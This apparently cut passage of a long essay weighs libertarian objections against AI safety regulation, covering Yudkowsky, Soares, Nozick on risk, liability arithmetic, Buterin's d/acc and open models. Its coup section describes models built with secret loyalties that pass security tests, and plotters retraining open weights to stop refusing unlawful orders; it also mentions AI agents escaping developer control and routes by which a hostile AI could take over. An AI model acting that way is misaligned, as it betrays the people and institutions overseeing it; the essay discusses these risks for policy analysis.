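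Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no in *Are you anti-technology?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They advocate nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They would let people buy even a mad invention if it endangered only customers who understood the risk. They also applaud London's coal-fired industrialisation, even though it gave bystanders lung cancer, because it made people so much better off. A strict libertarian might object that the bystanders never agreed to breathe the smoke.

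These safety advocates say AI differs from other technologies in "scope". A person can gamble with their own life, their customers' lives, bystanders' lives or the whole species, and the advocates object absolutely only to gambling with the whole species.

Yudkowsky held similar views long before anyone accused him of betrayal. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky proposed a "libertarian test" of whether you think first of laws to pass or laws to repeal, and he mostly wanted to repeal them. He thought an unemployed person should be able to drive someone to work for five dollars without registering a business or losing benefits, and that builders should face fewer obstacles to building homes. He called himself "not an absolute libertarian" because he would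 also keep some safety nets.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the same position. His *AI #132 Part 2* (2025) complained that an article by the head of the Cato Institute merely repeated the institute's standard arguments against regulation, but added that those arguments are mostly correct in most contexts. Scott Alexander wrote in a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets". The charge of betrayal hardly fits Alexander, who had already written a long critique of libertarianism in the early 2010s.

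Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the point more generally in *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024). He wrote that someone can be an accelerationist about housing, transport, health care and space and still be concerned about AI. He thought technology was more like a search down branching paths, where the choice of path usually matters more than the speed, than a line along which people move faster or slower.

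None of this shows that AI deserves to be the exception.

### Mowshowitz's dial of progress

In June 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considered highly intelligent and well-meaning, had answered warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He theorized that they thought public debate couldn't handle exceptions. On this view, society has a single dial that sets how much people may do without permission, in AI, energy, housing and everything else. Anyone who warns about AI turns the dial down for everything, whatever they say about housing. People who favor progress should therefore support it in every area, and whether an argument is sound matters less than which way it turns the dial.

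His best evidence came from the pandemic. In March 2020 Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to catch the virus under controlled conditions and then isolate themselves. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because governments could send only "a very blunt set of messages". Cowen reasoned this way about the pandemic three years before the quarrel over AI, but that doesn't show he dismissed the risk of extinction for the same reason. Explaining Cowen's motives also doesn't answer his arguments, though Mowshowitz had already done that at length.

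Mowshowitz also half believed that progress had a single dial. If it did, he would turn it up about as far as it would go, even for AI, because a richer and saner society would make better decisions about AI. He offered the optimists a trade. Safety advocates would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and would push less for a slowdown and more for safety spending. In return, the optimists would stop using arguments they knew to be bad and would privately support targeted safety work.

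Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's big AI safety bills, is also one of the state's leading advocates of building more homes. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed one of those AI bills, SB 53, and less than two weeks later signed a Wiener bill that allows taller apartment blocks near public transport. The two laws show that a state can regulate AI more strictly while making it easier to build homes. But people who oppose data centres often combine worries about AI with complaints about land, water and electricity prices, so fear of one technology can still make it harder to build other things.

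### The same future, later

Some safety advocates answer that they still want what the Extropians wanted and disagree only about when. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth in mind and personality and "life without bound, without end". He wrote that a friendly superintelligence might offer everyone a choice between staying on Earth and uploading their mind to a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. He has not renounced that ambition, and he and Soares still want to make people more intelligent.

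Alexander makes the most attractive version of this offer on behalf of *AI 2040*, the plan to delay superintelligence until that year. If Cowen wants double-digit economic growth in the 2030s, Alexander promises triple-digit growth, and if Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Alexander promises one by 2035. Under the plan, AIs as able as the best human scientists would do the work inside guarded data centres, and nobody would build anything smarter until researchers knew how to make it safe.

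The offer depends on AI becoming as powerful as safety advocates expect and on people controlling it at that level, which nobody has yet done. Alexander admits that if AI would otherwise bring only a few clever innovations by the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. Safety advocates also differ on what they mean by "later". If the wait lasts the thirty years that Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, most people now aged sixty will die before it ends. Cryonics would reduce that loss if it worked, but nobody has ever revived a frozen person.

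The 2001 text also complicates the claim that Yudkowsky was a libertarian who came to favour central power. He already expected a friendly superintelligence to become an operating system for the Solar System, which he called the Sysop. It would let people do almost anything, but would intervene if somebody tried to create and torture another mind. He argued that if every AI governed its own domain instead, one would eventually attack the others or torture minds behind defences that nobody could break. The AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to become the Sysop, and he said he would drop the idea if someone refuted his reasons.

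So even in 2001 he did not object to a single authority that nobody could escape, as long as no human held it. He distrusted officials and hoped to build something more trustworthy, but now he wants officials to stop companies from building it.

### What safety advocates said about regulation before 2015

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that delay was dangerous in itself. In *Keeping AI at bay*, a message to the Extropian list, he accused Bill Joy of treating a 60% risk of extinction and a 20% risk as equally disastrous, and said he had explained in detail why slowing down made things worse. One reason was that he thought the AI problem would be much harder if nanotechnology came first.

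Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, challenged Yudkowsky to take politics seriously. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the best researchers. In the emails that followed, he challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) admitted that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate AI, but argued that unsafe AI was very likely without regulation. Yudkowsky replied that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

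Hibbard's side of that argument has held up well. By 2023 Yudkowsky was also arguing that the danger was great enough to require government action. His institute has since met his own challenge by proposing a treaty with numerical limits.

Yudkowsky left some room for regulation, and others in his circle were less opposed to it than he was. In a chapter of the 2008 book that also contained Caplan's warning about totalitarianism, he wrote that building a political majority could sometimes work if its supporters had decades. Around 2010 the institute said it worked on friendly AI partly because a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. A survey it issued in 2013 listed regulation among the most promising medium-term measures.

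Nearly all these objections were practical, like the libertarianism Yudkowsky described in 2011. He said that regulation would fail or backfire, not that governments had no right to try.

| Question | Yudkowsky, 2001–2016 | Yudkowsky, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would delay reduce the danger? | No, it could increase it | Yes |
| Can governments delay AI for long? | No, because computers are everywhere | Only through a worldwide treaty on specialised chips |
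| Can the leading developers be trusted? | The best researchers would probably work there | No |
| Should governments regulate less outside AI? | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Should people eventually build superintelligence? | Yes, soon | Yes, once they know how to make it safe |

Between the two columns, AI advanced faster than most people expected, and training it came to depend on chips that governments could track. The technical work also disappointed the people doing it. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares (2023) wrote that he had spent years on research partly because he did not expect government intervention to work. The research, he wrote, "hasn't panned out", and he now turned to governments "as a last resort".

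Yudkowsky also lost whatever faith he had in the developers. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes him describing them as "crazed mad scientists". He thought OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but wanted the law to treat every company the same. After his TIME article, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might have been wrong to assume that nobody among the public would support a shutdown.

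This record makes the change of mind reasonable, but although the failure of technical research increases the danger, it gives no reason to expect Congress to act more wisely. Soares admits he doesn't expect a shutdown to work, so he is asking people to accept a large increase in state power for what he considers a poor chance of success.

Other safety advocates found a more encouraging argument in the regulations that libertarians hate, which show that governments can slow technology down. *We can prevent progress* lists technologies that governments have slowed almost to a halt, including nuclear energy, some genetic engineering and vaccines against strep A. The list also shows that such regulation can do harm. The FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

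### Asking for state power without apology

Soares regrets having to ask governments for help, but campaigners who never expected markets to solve the problem have no reason to share his regret. PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful general AI systems until they can show that the systems are safe. This is an application of the precautionary principle, which the group presents as common sense. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, argued in 2023 that the AI safety field had neglected public campaigning, partly because of unfounded reservations about it.

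Yudkowsky has moved some of the way towards the techno-libertarians. As a child he read the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxes depend on a gun to somebody's head, and concluded that government is violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) still counts himself among old-fashioned "liberaltarians", but he insists on distinguishing two kinds of violence, and expects them to roll their eyes at the distinction. He also tells anyone tempted to attack an AI company that an attack would achieve nothing, because everybody else would keep racing, and that only a worldwide treaty on the hardware could work.

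Alexander (2026) defended state action on more mundane grounds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compared the rules in the plan to delay superintelligence with American controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and the pharmacies that buy from them register and accept inspections. He guessed that similar rules would make the chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95% of American industries, up from about half. He also acknowledged real losses of freedom, since the plan would ban the training of new open-weight models and governments might have to tax consumer chips for a while.

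His comparison is fair, but it doesn't entirely help his case, because rules aimed at factories can affect people far beyond them. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says the drug rules are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who sometimes face crippling shortages.

### Hendrycks and Thierer at Brookings

The two sides met on 14 September 2023 in an online discussion among Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Adam Thierer of R Street and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Brookings published the transcript as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

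Hendrycks's argument did not depend on trusting government. He said AI companies would like to be more careful, but each fears that its caution would hand the lead to a more reckless competitor. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then raised capital to compete. Employees who disliked this left to found Anthropic, and competition pushed Anthropic into behaving in much the same way. This can happen without anyone being wicked, just as rival countries build huge nuclear arsenals that none of them wants. For the next few years, he worried more about this pressure and about malicious use than about AI with goals of its own.

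Thierer answered that AI policy was turning into "an all-out war on computation". He listed licences, controls on chips, surveillance of scientists, talk of bombing data centres, and a plan to put the most powerful systems on a single island. The man running Britain's AI safety effort had proposed the island, though Yudkowsky had suggested something similar to Horgan in 2016. Thierer thought these proposals would replace a hypothetical existential risk with a real one, worldwide government control. He also thought they would fail, because China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers to America's 118, and the United Arab Emirates had just released a powerful open model, Falcon 180B.

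Hendrycks correctly replied that Thierer had mostly counted supercomputers built on ordinary processors. AI needs graphics chips, and American companies dominate their supply. Thierer's figures were also out of date. They match a list from 2019, and by June 2023 the United States led China by 150 to 134. Falcon's developers, in the United Arab Emirates, had trained it on Amazon's cloud.

Thierer's argument was stronger on existing laws. He said the United States had 434 federal agencies, and several were already regulating AI in medicine, cars and drones. He joked that he was not usually "an apologist for the administrative state", but he saw no reason to add another layer of regulation before using what already existed. Hadfield agreed that existing agencies could do a good deal, but objected that officials could not see what private laboratories were building and that academics could not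 reproduce it.

By the end, Thierer had accepted some model registration, a good deal of transparency and, in some cases, safety standards stronger than voluntary best practice. He never said what he would do if the hypothetical risk turned out to be real. Hendrycks had accepted that countries would struggle to coordinate on any but the largest risks, but he didn't explain what would stop an international regulator from acquiring more power than it needed.

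### Can an exception stay an exception?

Critics reply that everyone who wants to restrict a technology thinks that technology is the exception. Alexander concedes this, writing that a rule against holding back technology unless doing so is justified "does zero work", because nobody thinks their own case is unjustified. *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay on the blog From the New World, warns that technology has always had enemies no evidence will persuade, and that nuclear physicists failed to defend their industry against them.

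Safety advocates disagree about which technologies besides AI should be exceptions. One effective altruist had balked at regulating AI like medicines, but decided after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face that governments should treat AI like nuclear technology. This person thought onerous regulation of nuclear technology was probably good. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, list nuclear energy among the technologies they champion.

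Judging a technology by how far its harm could spread is a better answer than simply claiming that AI is special. A bad drug kills its patients and a reactor accident harms a region, so neither could justify the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want for AI. In 2023 Alexander defended a similar test with a rule for gamblers. Someone who wins three quarters of their even-money bets should keep betting, but never with everything they have. If they bet it all each time, their chance of surviving ten bets is 0.75 to the tenth power, or less than 6%. Most inventions risk only part of what people have, so civilisation can keep trying them. One reader objected that refusing a technology can also mean betting everything.

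But anyone can claim that a technology threatens the whole species. In 2008 campaigners sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. That danger met the test of scope, but the evidence didn't support it. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails in the same way, because it supports an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the related complaint that the case for doom can't be falsified. This is a strong objection whenever an advocate treats an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of cunning.

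Libertarians also question the value of a principle that people set aside whenever the stakes are high. Governments usually justify emergency powers by pointing to high stakes, so a freedom with an exception for high stakes may fail to protect people just when they need it.

Soares answers that he hasn't compromised his principle. A man's right to swing his fist ends at his neighbour's nose, and a factory that fills the air with lead dust should pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, he argues, a company that risks everyone's life should buy their consent. Because nobody could collect after extinction, it would have to pay each person in advance, which Soares calls "apocalypse insurance". If the company can't afford this, he considers taking the risk anyway a kind of theft.

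If people would accept $10,000 each to run a 1% risk of death, a company that imposed that risk on 8.2 billion people would owe $82 trillion, about two thirds of the world's yearly output. Requiring the company to insure against that risk would therefore amount to a ban. At the same rate, a one-in-a-million risk would come to a dollar each, or $8.2 billion in total, which the leading companies could pay.

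Somebody would still have to set the price. Soares suggests prediction markets, but they share the defect he saw in ordinary insurance, since nobody who correctly bets on extinction will collect. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme and instead advocates a shutdown enforced by states.

In a LessWrong discussion of e/acc, a commenter who described themselves as "pro-AI" was committed to not banning technology, "come what may", while admitting that major catastrophes were possible. That position protects the freedom to invent more firmly than Soares's does, but it also requires people who never made that commitment to accept any catastrophes that result.

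Soares and Alexander differ on when the exception should end. Soares wants a shutdown until people work out what they are doing or become intelligent enough to do it properly, but he doesn't say who would judge that. Alexander supports a plan that aims to hand control of nuclear weapons and similar powers in 2040 to AIs that researchers are very certain they can trust. If those AIs then said making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, he would wait.

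## The case that AI safety protects liberty

Soares argued that a company that endangers people's lives should pay them in advance. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher whom many libertarians take as their starting point, had examined almost the same idea half a century earlier. His chapter on risk supports one of four liberal arguments for limiting AI. The others are about coups, emergencies and which technologies to build first. Each of the four has a step that a libertarian can reasonably reject.

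### Risks that nobody agreed to

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked why anyone should forbid an injury if the person who causes it pays full compensation. One of his answers was that people would live in fear of being injured. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person was lucky. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month jumping at noises. Nobody will compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. Nozick added that money may not make up for some injuries, and that an attacker can't be sure he will be able to pay.

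Nozick applied this to acts that may turn out to be harmless. If someone plays Russian roulette on you, you may stop him in self-defence, and you owe him nothing for his lost enjoyment. If a manufacturer wants to use a very dangerous process that is efficient and does no damage when all goes well, the neighbours may stop him without compensating him for lost profits. Nozick treated an epileptic driver differently. Nearly everyone drives, so people who forbid him to drive in order to protect themselves must compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. An AI company is much more like the manufacturer, because hardly anyone trains frontier models and the company has other ways to make money.

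The same reasoning supports Nozick's case for having a state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought that people who enforce their own rights outside the main protection agency put their neighbours at enormous risk, and that the agency may therefore forbid them to do so if it compensates them. A libertarian who accepts a minimal state on these grounds has already accepted that risk can justify a prohibition. Some reject Nozick's argument. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that it fails at every step and that Nozick implicitly treated natural rights as less than absolute.

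Many libertarians would rather let an AI company go ahead and make it pay for any damage. That works only if the company can pay. Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, or $20 billion a year on average. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance, saving the public an average of $10 billion a year. The safeguard is worth buying, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability may not be enough to make it buy one.

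| Developer's assets | Average yearly cost of liability | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

A developer worth $2 trillion would buy the safeguard to protect itself, but one worth $100 billion would be spending $2 billion to save $500 million. If the smaller developer caused the disaster, victims would collect five cents for every dollar they lost. Relying on liability alone therefore gives the poorest developers the least reason to be careful and favors companies with little to lose.

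A law could require developers to insure against the whole $2 trillion loss, and insurers would then charge much less to a developer that bought the safeguard. But American property and casualty insurers together have only a little over $1 trillion of capital. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts should instead award punitive damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident that cost $10 million had one chance in a hundred of becoming the $2 trillion disaster, the developer would owe an extra $20 billion. The company worth $100 billion could pay that, but the approach fails if the first accident is the disaster.

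The weakest step in the argument from risk is deciding how much risk is too much, and Nozick never found a principled line. He noticed that mines and railways can endanger passers-by as much as Russian roulette does, if the gun has enough chambers. He considered a cutoff based on the chance of harm multiplied by its size, but people who believe in natural rights think that even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so they have no minimum harm on which to base the cutoff.

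Driving offers a rough benchmark for the risks people accept from one another. American drivers kill about 7,500 pedestrians a year, or one resident in 45,000, and few people think that driving violates anyone's rights. A company that imposed a 1% chance of extinction in a year would impose 450 times that risk, while a one-in-a-million chance would be well below it. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. The public gets that return from driving but not from the training of frontier models, although it may get cures instead. In any case, nobody knows how large the risk from AI is.

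### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could help someone seize a country even if the AI obeyed orders. Anyone attempting a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

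Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each 99% likely to obey. If they decided independently, all 1,000 would obey only about once in 23,000 attempts. If machines replaced all but ten, the chance that all ten would obey would be about 90%. Real soldiers watch one another and a coup can survive some refusals, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but each person replaced is one fewer who might refuse.

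Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways in which AI could help a plotter:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which would pass the army's security tests and show itself only after the army had deployed the system.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the best models to themselves, and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons while their opponents made do with worse ones.

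AI may weaken soldiers' willingness to refuse even before it replaces them. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) reports testimony from Israeli officers that choosing targets with AI made them feel absolved when they killed civilians, because the machine seemed to have made the choice. Grossman thinks talk of an AI apocalypse is mostly a distraction, so he isn't trying to help the safety advocates' case.

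The proposed safeguards resemble the checks on power in a constitution. Developers would write rules against using AI in a coup and train their systems to follow them, no matter who gave the order. Outsiders would search the systems for hidden loyalties. Several parties, not just the developer and the president, would have access to the strongest models. Governments would define what they may use advanced AI for and monitor the leading developers more closely. They would also buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's systems could not spread through the whole state.

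The argument is weakest where it moves from clever software to physical force. A model can plan a coup, but until armies have large numbers of autonomous weapons, people will still have to carry it out, for example by arresting judges. One possible answer is that governments should settle the rules before they buy the weapons. The argument also assumes that people will be able to make powerful AI obey them, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear that they won't. One system can't be both perfectly obedient and out of control, but nobody knows in advance which kind a company will build, so a liberal has reason to guard against both.

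### How emergencies enlarge the state

Robert Higgs, a libertarian economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew largely through wars and depressions. In a crisis, people demand that the government act, and it takes new powers. It later gives some back, but never quite all, because officials and interest groups want to keep them and the public has got used to them. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed the banks under a law Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

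Safety advocates can use this argument to support regulation, though Higgs did not. If an AI disaster would bring emergency powers that last for decades, a modest rule that prevents the disaster also prevents those powers. Before September 2001, for example, reinforced cockpit doors would have cost tens of thousands of dollars per aircraft and might well have kept the hijackers from the controls. Instead, the attacks led to a federal agency that searches every air passenger and a secret programme that collected Americans' phone records.

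Suppose a libertarian thinks that emergency rule after an AI disaster would take away fifty times as much freedom as a modest regulation would today. The regulation is then worth having if it cuts the chance of emergency rule by more than two percentage points.

Samuel Hammond expects AI to put states under pressure even without a single great disaster. In *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond (2023) compares AI to x-ray glasses that everybody suddenly owns. Even if only a few people used them to do harm, everyone else would need protection, so security measures on the scale of those after the September 11 attacks could spread into every part of civil life. He fears that institutions would otherwise collapse. In an instalment that the Foundation for American Innovation posted that August, he complained that people who work on AI safety mostly consider AI's direct effects and overlook its effects on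 institutions.

Hammond's historical model is the printing press. In the concluding instalment, from the Foundation for American Innovation in September, he writes that printing led to civil wars and uprisings, and eventually to stronger nation-states. He expects powerful AI in everyone's hands to be at least as destabilising. Cowen used the same invention to argue for going ahead with AI, but the fact that states emerged stronger should matter to a libertarian in particular.

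*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the idea using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Officials could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with their own powerful AI could make the state irrelevant. A libertarian who guards only against despotism may help cause the state to collapse, after which frightened people would probably welcome a despot.

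Because of the uncertainty, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that governments might need later.

Higgs's history also shows what can go wrong with that advice. To fight the Depression, Congress modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation on an agency left over from the First World War. Likewise, if Congress created an AI office for modest purposes, it would be the obvious one to enlarge in a panic, and officials would first use any legal powers they already had. Expiry dates are only a limited safeguard. The Patriot Act's power to collect business records, which officials used for the phone programme, was supposed to end in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

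The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a modest rule makes a crisis less likely without making the response to one worse. Reinforced cockpit doors meet both conditions because they stop hijackers and give officials no new powers. A rule that mainly sets up an agency can meet them only if the agency helps prevent crises.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, liked Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted to put most of the effort into protective technologies, such as reinforced doors. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) wrote that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is fundamentally different and deserves unusual care. He named his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI argument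 have too many plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power".

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained how making defence easier helps protect liberty. People who can easily defend themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland, can govern themselves in small units. If attacking is easier, they live in constant danger until the strongest party takes over, often by posing as everyone's protector. A society that wants to stay free should therefore develop technologies that make defence easier and avoid those that only a central authority can operate.

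His main example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories publish the virus's genetic sequence, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions within weeks. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home if infected. The outbreak ends within two months without anyone ordering a lockdown.

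The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. The outbreak still grows, but if 60% of people then cut their own transmission by two thirds, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

Buterin applies the same approach to AI by asking how a hostile system could take over. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another. Each of these attacks has a defence. Programmers can prove mathematically that important software has no exploitable flaws. Cleaner air and faster vaccine development protect against engineered viruses as well as natural ones. On social media, Community Notes lets users who normally disagree attach corrections to misleading posts. Buterin also wants wider use of zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a fact, such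 as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

He found one criticism from safety advocates persuasive. They argued that defences could take fifty years to build, while superintelligence might arrive within six, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work down. In response, he considered two kinds of rules that he thought were compatible with his principles.

He would start with liability, placing as much of it as possible on users. Users decide what an AI does, and making them liable would give developers a reason to sell tools that follow users' intentions rather than agents that pursue their own plans. Since some users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also hold developers and the companies that run AI services responsible. He even suggested making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in an attack, which would give every hospital and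 power company a reason to secure its computers.

If liability were not enough, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not those in home computers, would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permission every week. Each signature would apply to all of these chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army or switch off only one critic's machines.

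That design answers a libertarian objection to most regulation, that officials apply it selectively. But it also lets any one of three bodies halt most of the world's AI by not signing. If each had a 2% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown that year would be nearly 6%. Buterin regards both kinds of rule as stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

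The plan is weakest if attackers keep the advantage no matter what people build. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to install filters and secure software almost everywhere, and Nielsen worries that some dangers have no defence at all. Defenders also have seventeen years in the 2042 story, although Buterin accepts that superintelligence could come in five. Funding is also difficult, because a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy earns its inventor little. Buterin proposes paying for such work through funds that many donors direct together. This is consistent with his principles, but such funds have so far financed projects far smaller than rebuilding the world's ventilation.

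### Which safeguards survive the objections

Libertarians can object that talk of risk would justify any restriction. Nearly everything people do endangers somebody, and if Nozick couldn't say how much danger is too much, officials will decide for themselves. Grossman makes the opposite complaint, that apocalyptic fantasies help opponents of proven remedies for the harm AI already does. Grossman and these libertarians agree that a frightening enough story can lead a government to neglect evidence.

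Rules survive this objection if they make somebody prove the danger or put a price on it. Weil's punitive damages pass because a court first needs a real accident and evidence of how much worse it could have been. Compulsory insurance passes up to the amount of cover that insurers will sell. Disclosure laws also pass, since they do little more than forbid companies to hide what they know. A licence passes only if the law states which test a developer has to meet, so that a rejected applicant can go to court. An indefinite ban on research fails because nobody has said what evidence would end it, and a worldwide ban raises the further worry that enforcing it would lead to tyranny.

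Libertarians have a different objection, that the safeguards against coups strengthen the government that might stage one. Officials who inspect an AI company for secret loyalties learn how its systems work and could demand that the company make those systems loyal to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were as worried about heads of state as about company executives, but they still included closer government oversight of developers among their proposed safeguards.

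One test of their proposals is whether each would help if the president were the plotter. Buying AI systems from several suppliers would help, because the plotter would have to corrupt all of them. So would giving legislators and courts their own access to the best models, and publishing the rules that military AI must follow so that soldiers and citizens can tell when somebody has changed them. Secret supervision by the executive branch or merging the leading developers into one national project would make matters worse. Inspections could help or hurt, so inspectors should report to the legislature as well as to the president. Buterin pointed out that safety rules usually exempt the military and companies close to it, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. A law with that exemption fails the test, however strictly it regulates everyone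 else.

The dispute over open models is harder because both sides are defending liberty. If only a few companies can run the best AI, they can cut off customers they dislike, and a government can pressure them to do it. Nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. Many libertarians therefore see open models as the modern equivalent of a privately owned printing press, and believe that restricting them is the surest way to bring about the concentration of power that safety advocates say they fear.

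Open models protect against a small group keeping the best AI to itself, but they undermine another safeguard against coups. A company can train its model to refuse unlawful orders, and a plotter who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Releasing a model also doesn't give people the chips to run it. If a government has a million chips and a dissident has one, the government can get a million times as much work out of the same model.

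Buterin wants power spread widely, but he didn't think California's SB 1047 threatened open source. He complained instead that cheap models such as DeepSeek's had already made a threshold based on training cost outdated. A rule based on tests of what a model can do would stay useful longer and restrict fewer people.

The libertarian objection holds against a blanket ban on publishing model weights, which would take harmless models away from millions of people and leave a handful of companies in control of the rest. A narrower rule can meet the objection. A developer would have to withhold a model's weights only if independent tests showed that the model gave substantially more help with killing large numbers of people than anything already available. The restriction would end on a fixed date unless the government proved to a court that the danger remained. Meanwhile, defenders could use the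 model through the developer's servers to fix the weaknesses it had found. The developer would still have some power during the delay, so legislators would have to guarantee access for its critics as well as its customers.

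## Who asked for state control, and who imposed it

Critics who call AI safety advocates statists, meaning people who want the state to control much of what others do, tend to treat them as a single group with one programme. The table gives examples of what safety organisations and well-known figures asked for, from the lightest demands to the heaviest. It includes Altman and Amodei because critics usually group them with safety advocates. A dash means only that the table has no example.

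| Demand | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | – | SB 1047's sponsors | Anthropic | LawAI |
| Audits or outside testing | Aschenbrenner (voluntary) | SB 1047's sponsors | Davidson and colleagues | Amodei |
| Liability or a duty of care | Pause letter | SB 1047's sponsors; Weil | Americans for Responsible Innovation | – |
| Licensing, or power to block a release | Altman | Center for AI Policy | – | Amodei |
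| Speed limits | Pause letter (six months) | – | – | Amodei; Plan A |
| Treaty or other ban | Yudkowsky; PauseAI | PauseAI | Yudkowsky and Soares; Future of Life Institute | MIRI's researchers |

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobby group, published a model bill in 2024 that would require permits for the most powerful AI systems. After AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026, LawAI asked for mandatory incident reports, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government able to investigate and respond.

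These people want very different things. A company could meet every demand in the top row and still train any model it liked. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would bar it from training another GPT-4, which took twenty times the computing the treaty would allow. It is silly to call someone a statist for wanting companies to report accidents. The word does fit the treaty, although Yudkowsky wants such a powerful state for only one technology.

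Critics are right that some demands have grown, as Anthropic's did between 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. But Yudkowsky made the heaviest demand in the table in 2023, and other advocates still ask for little more than information.

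### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Unlike any of these people, the Trump administration had the power to stop a model, and it used that power in June 2026, even though Trump had returned to office promising to keep government out of the industry's way.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. White House officials argued for weeks about how to respond. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's executive order proposed 90 days of compulsory testing. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June.

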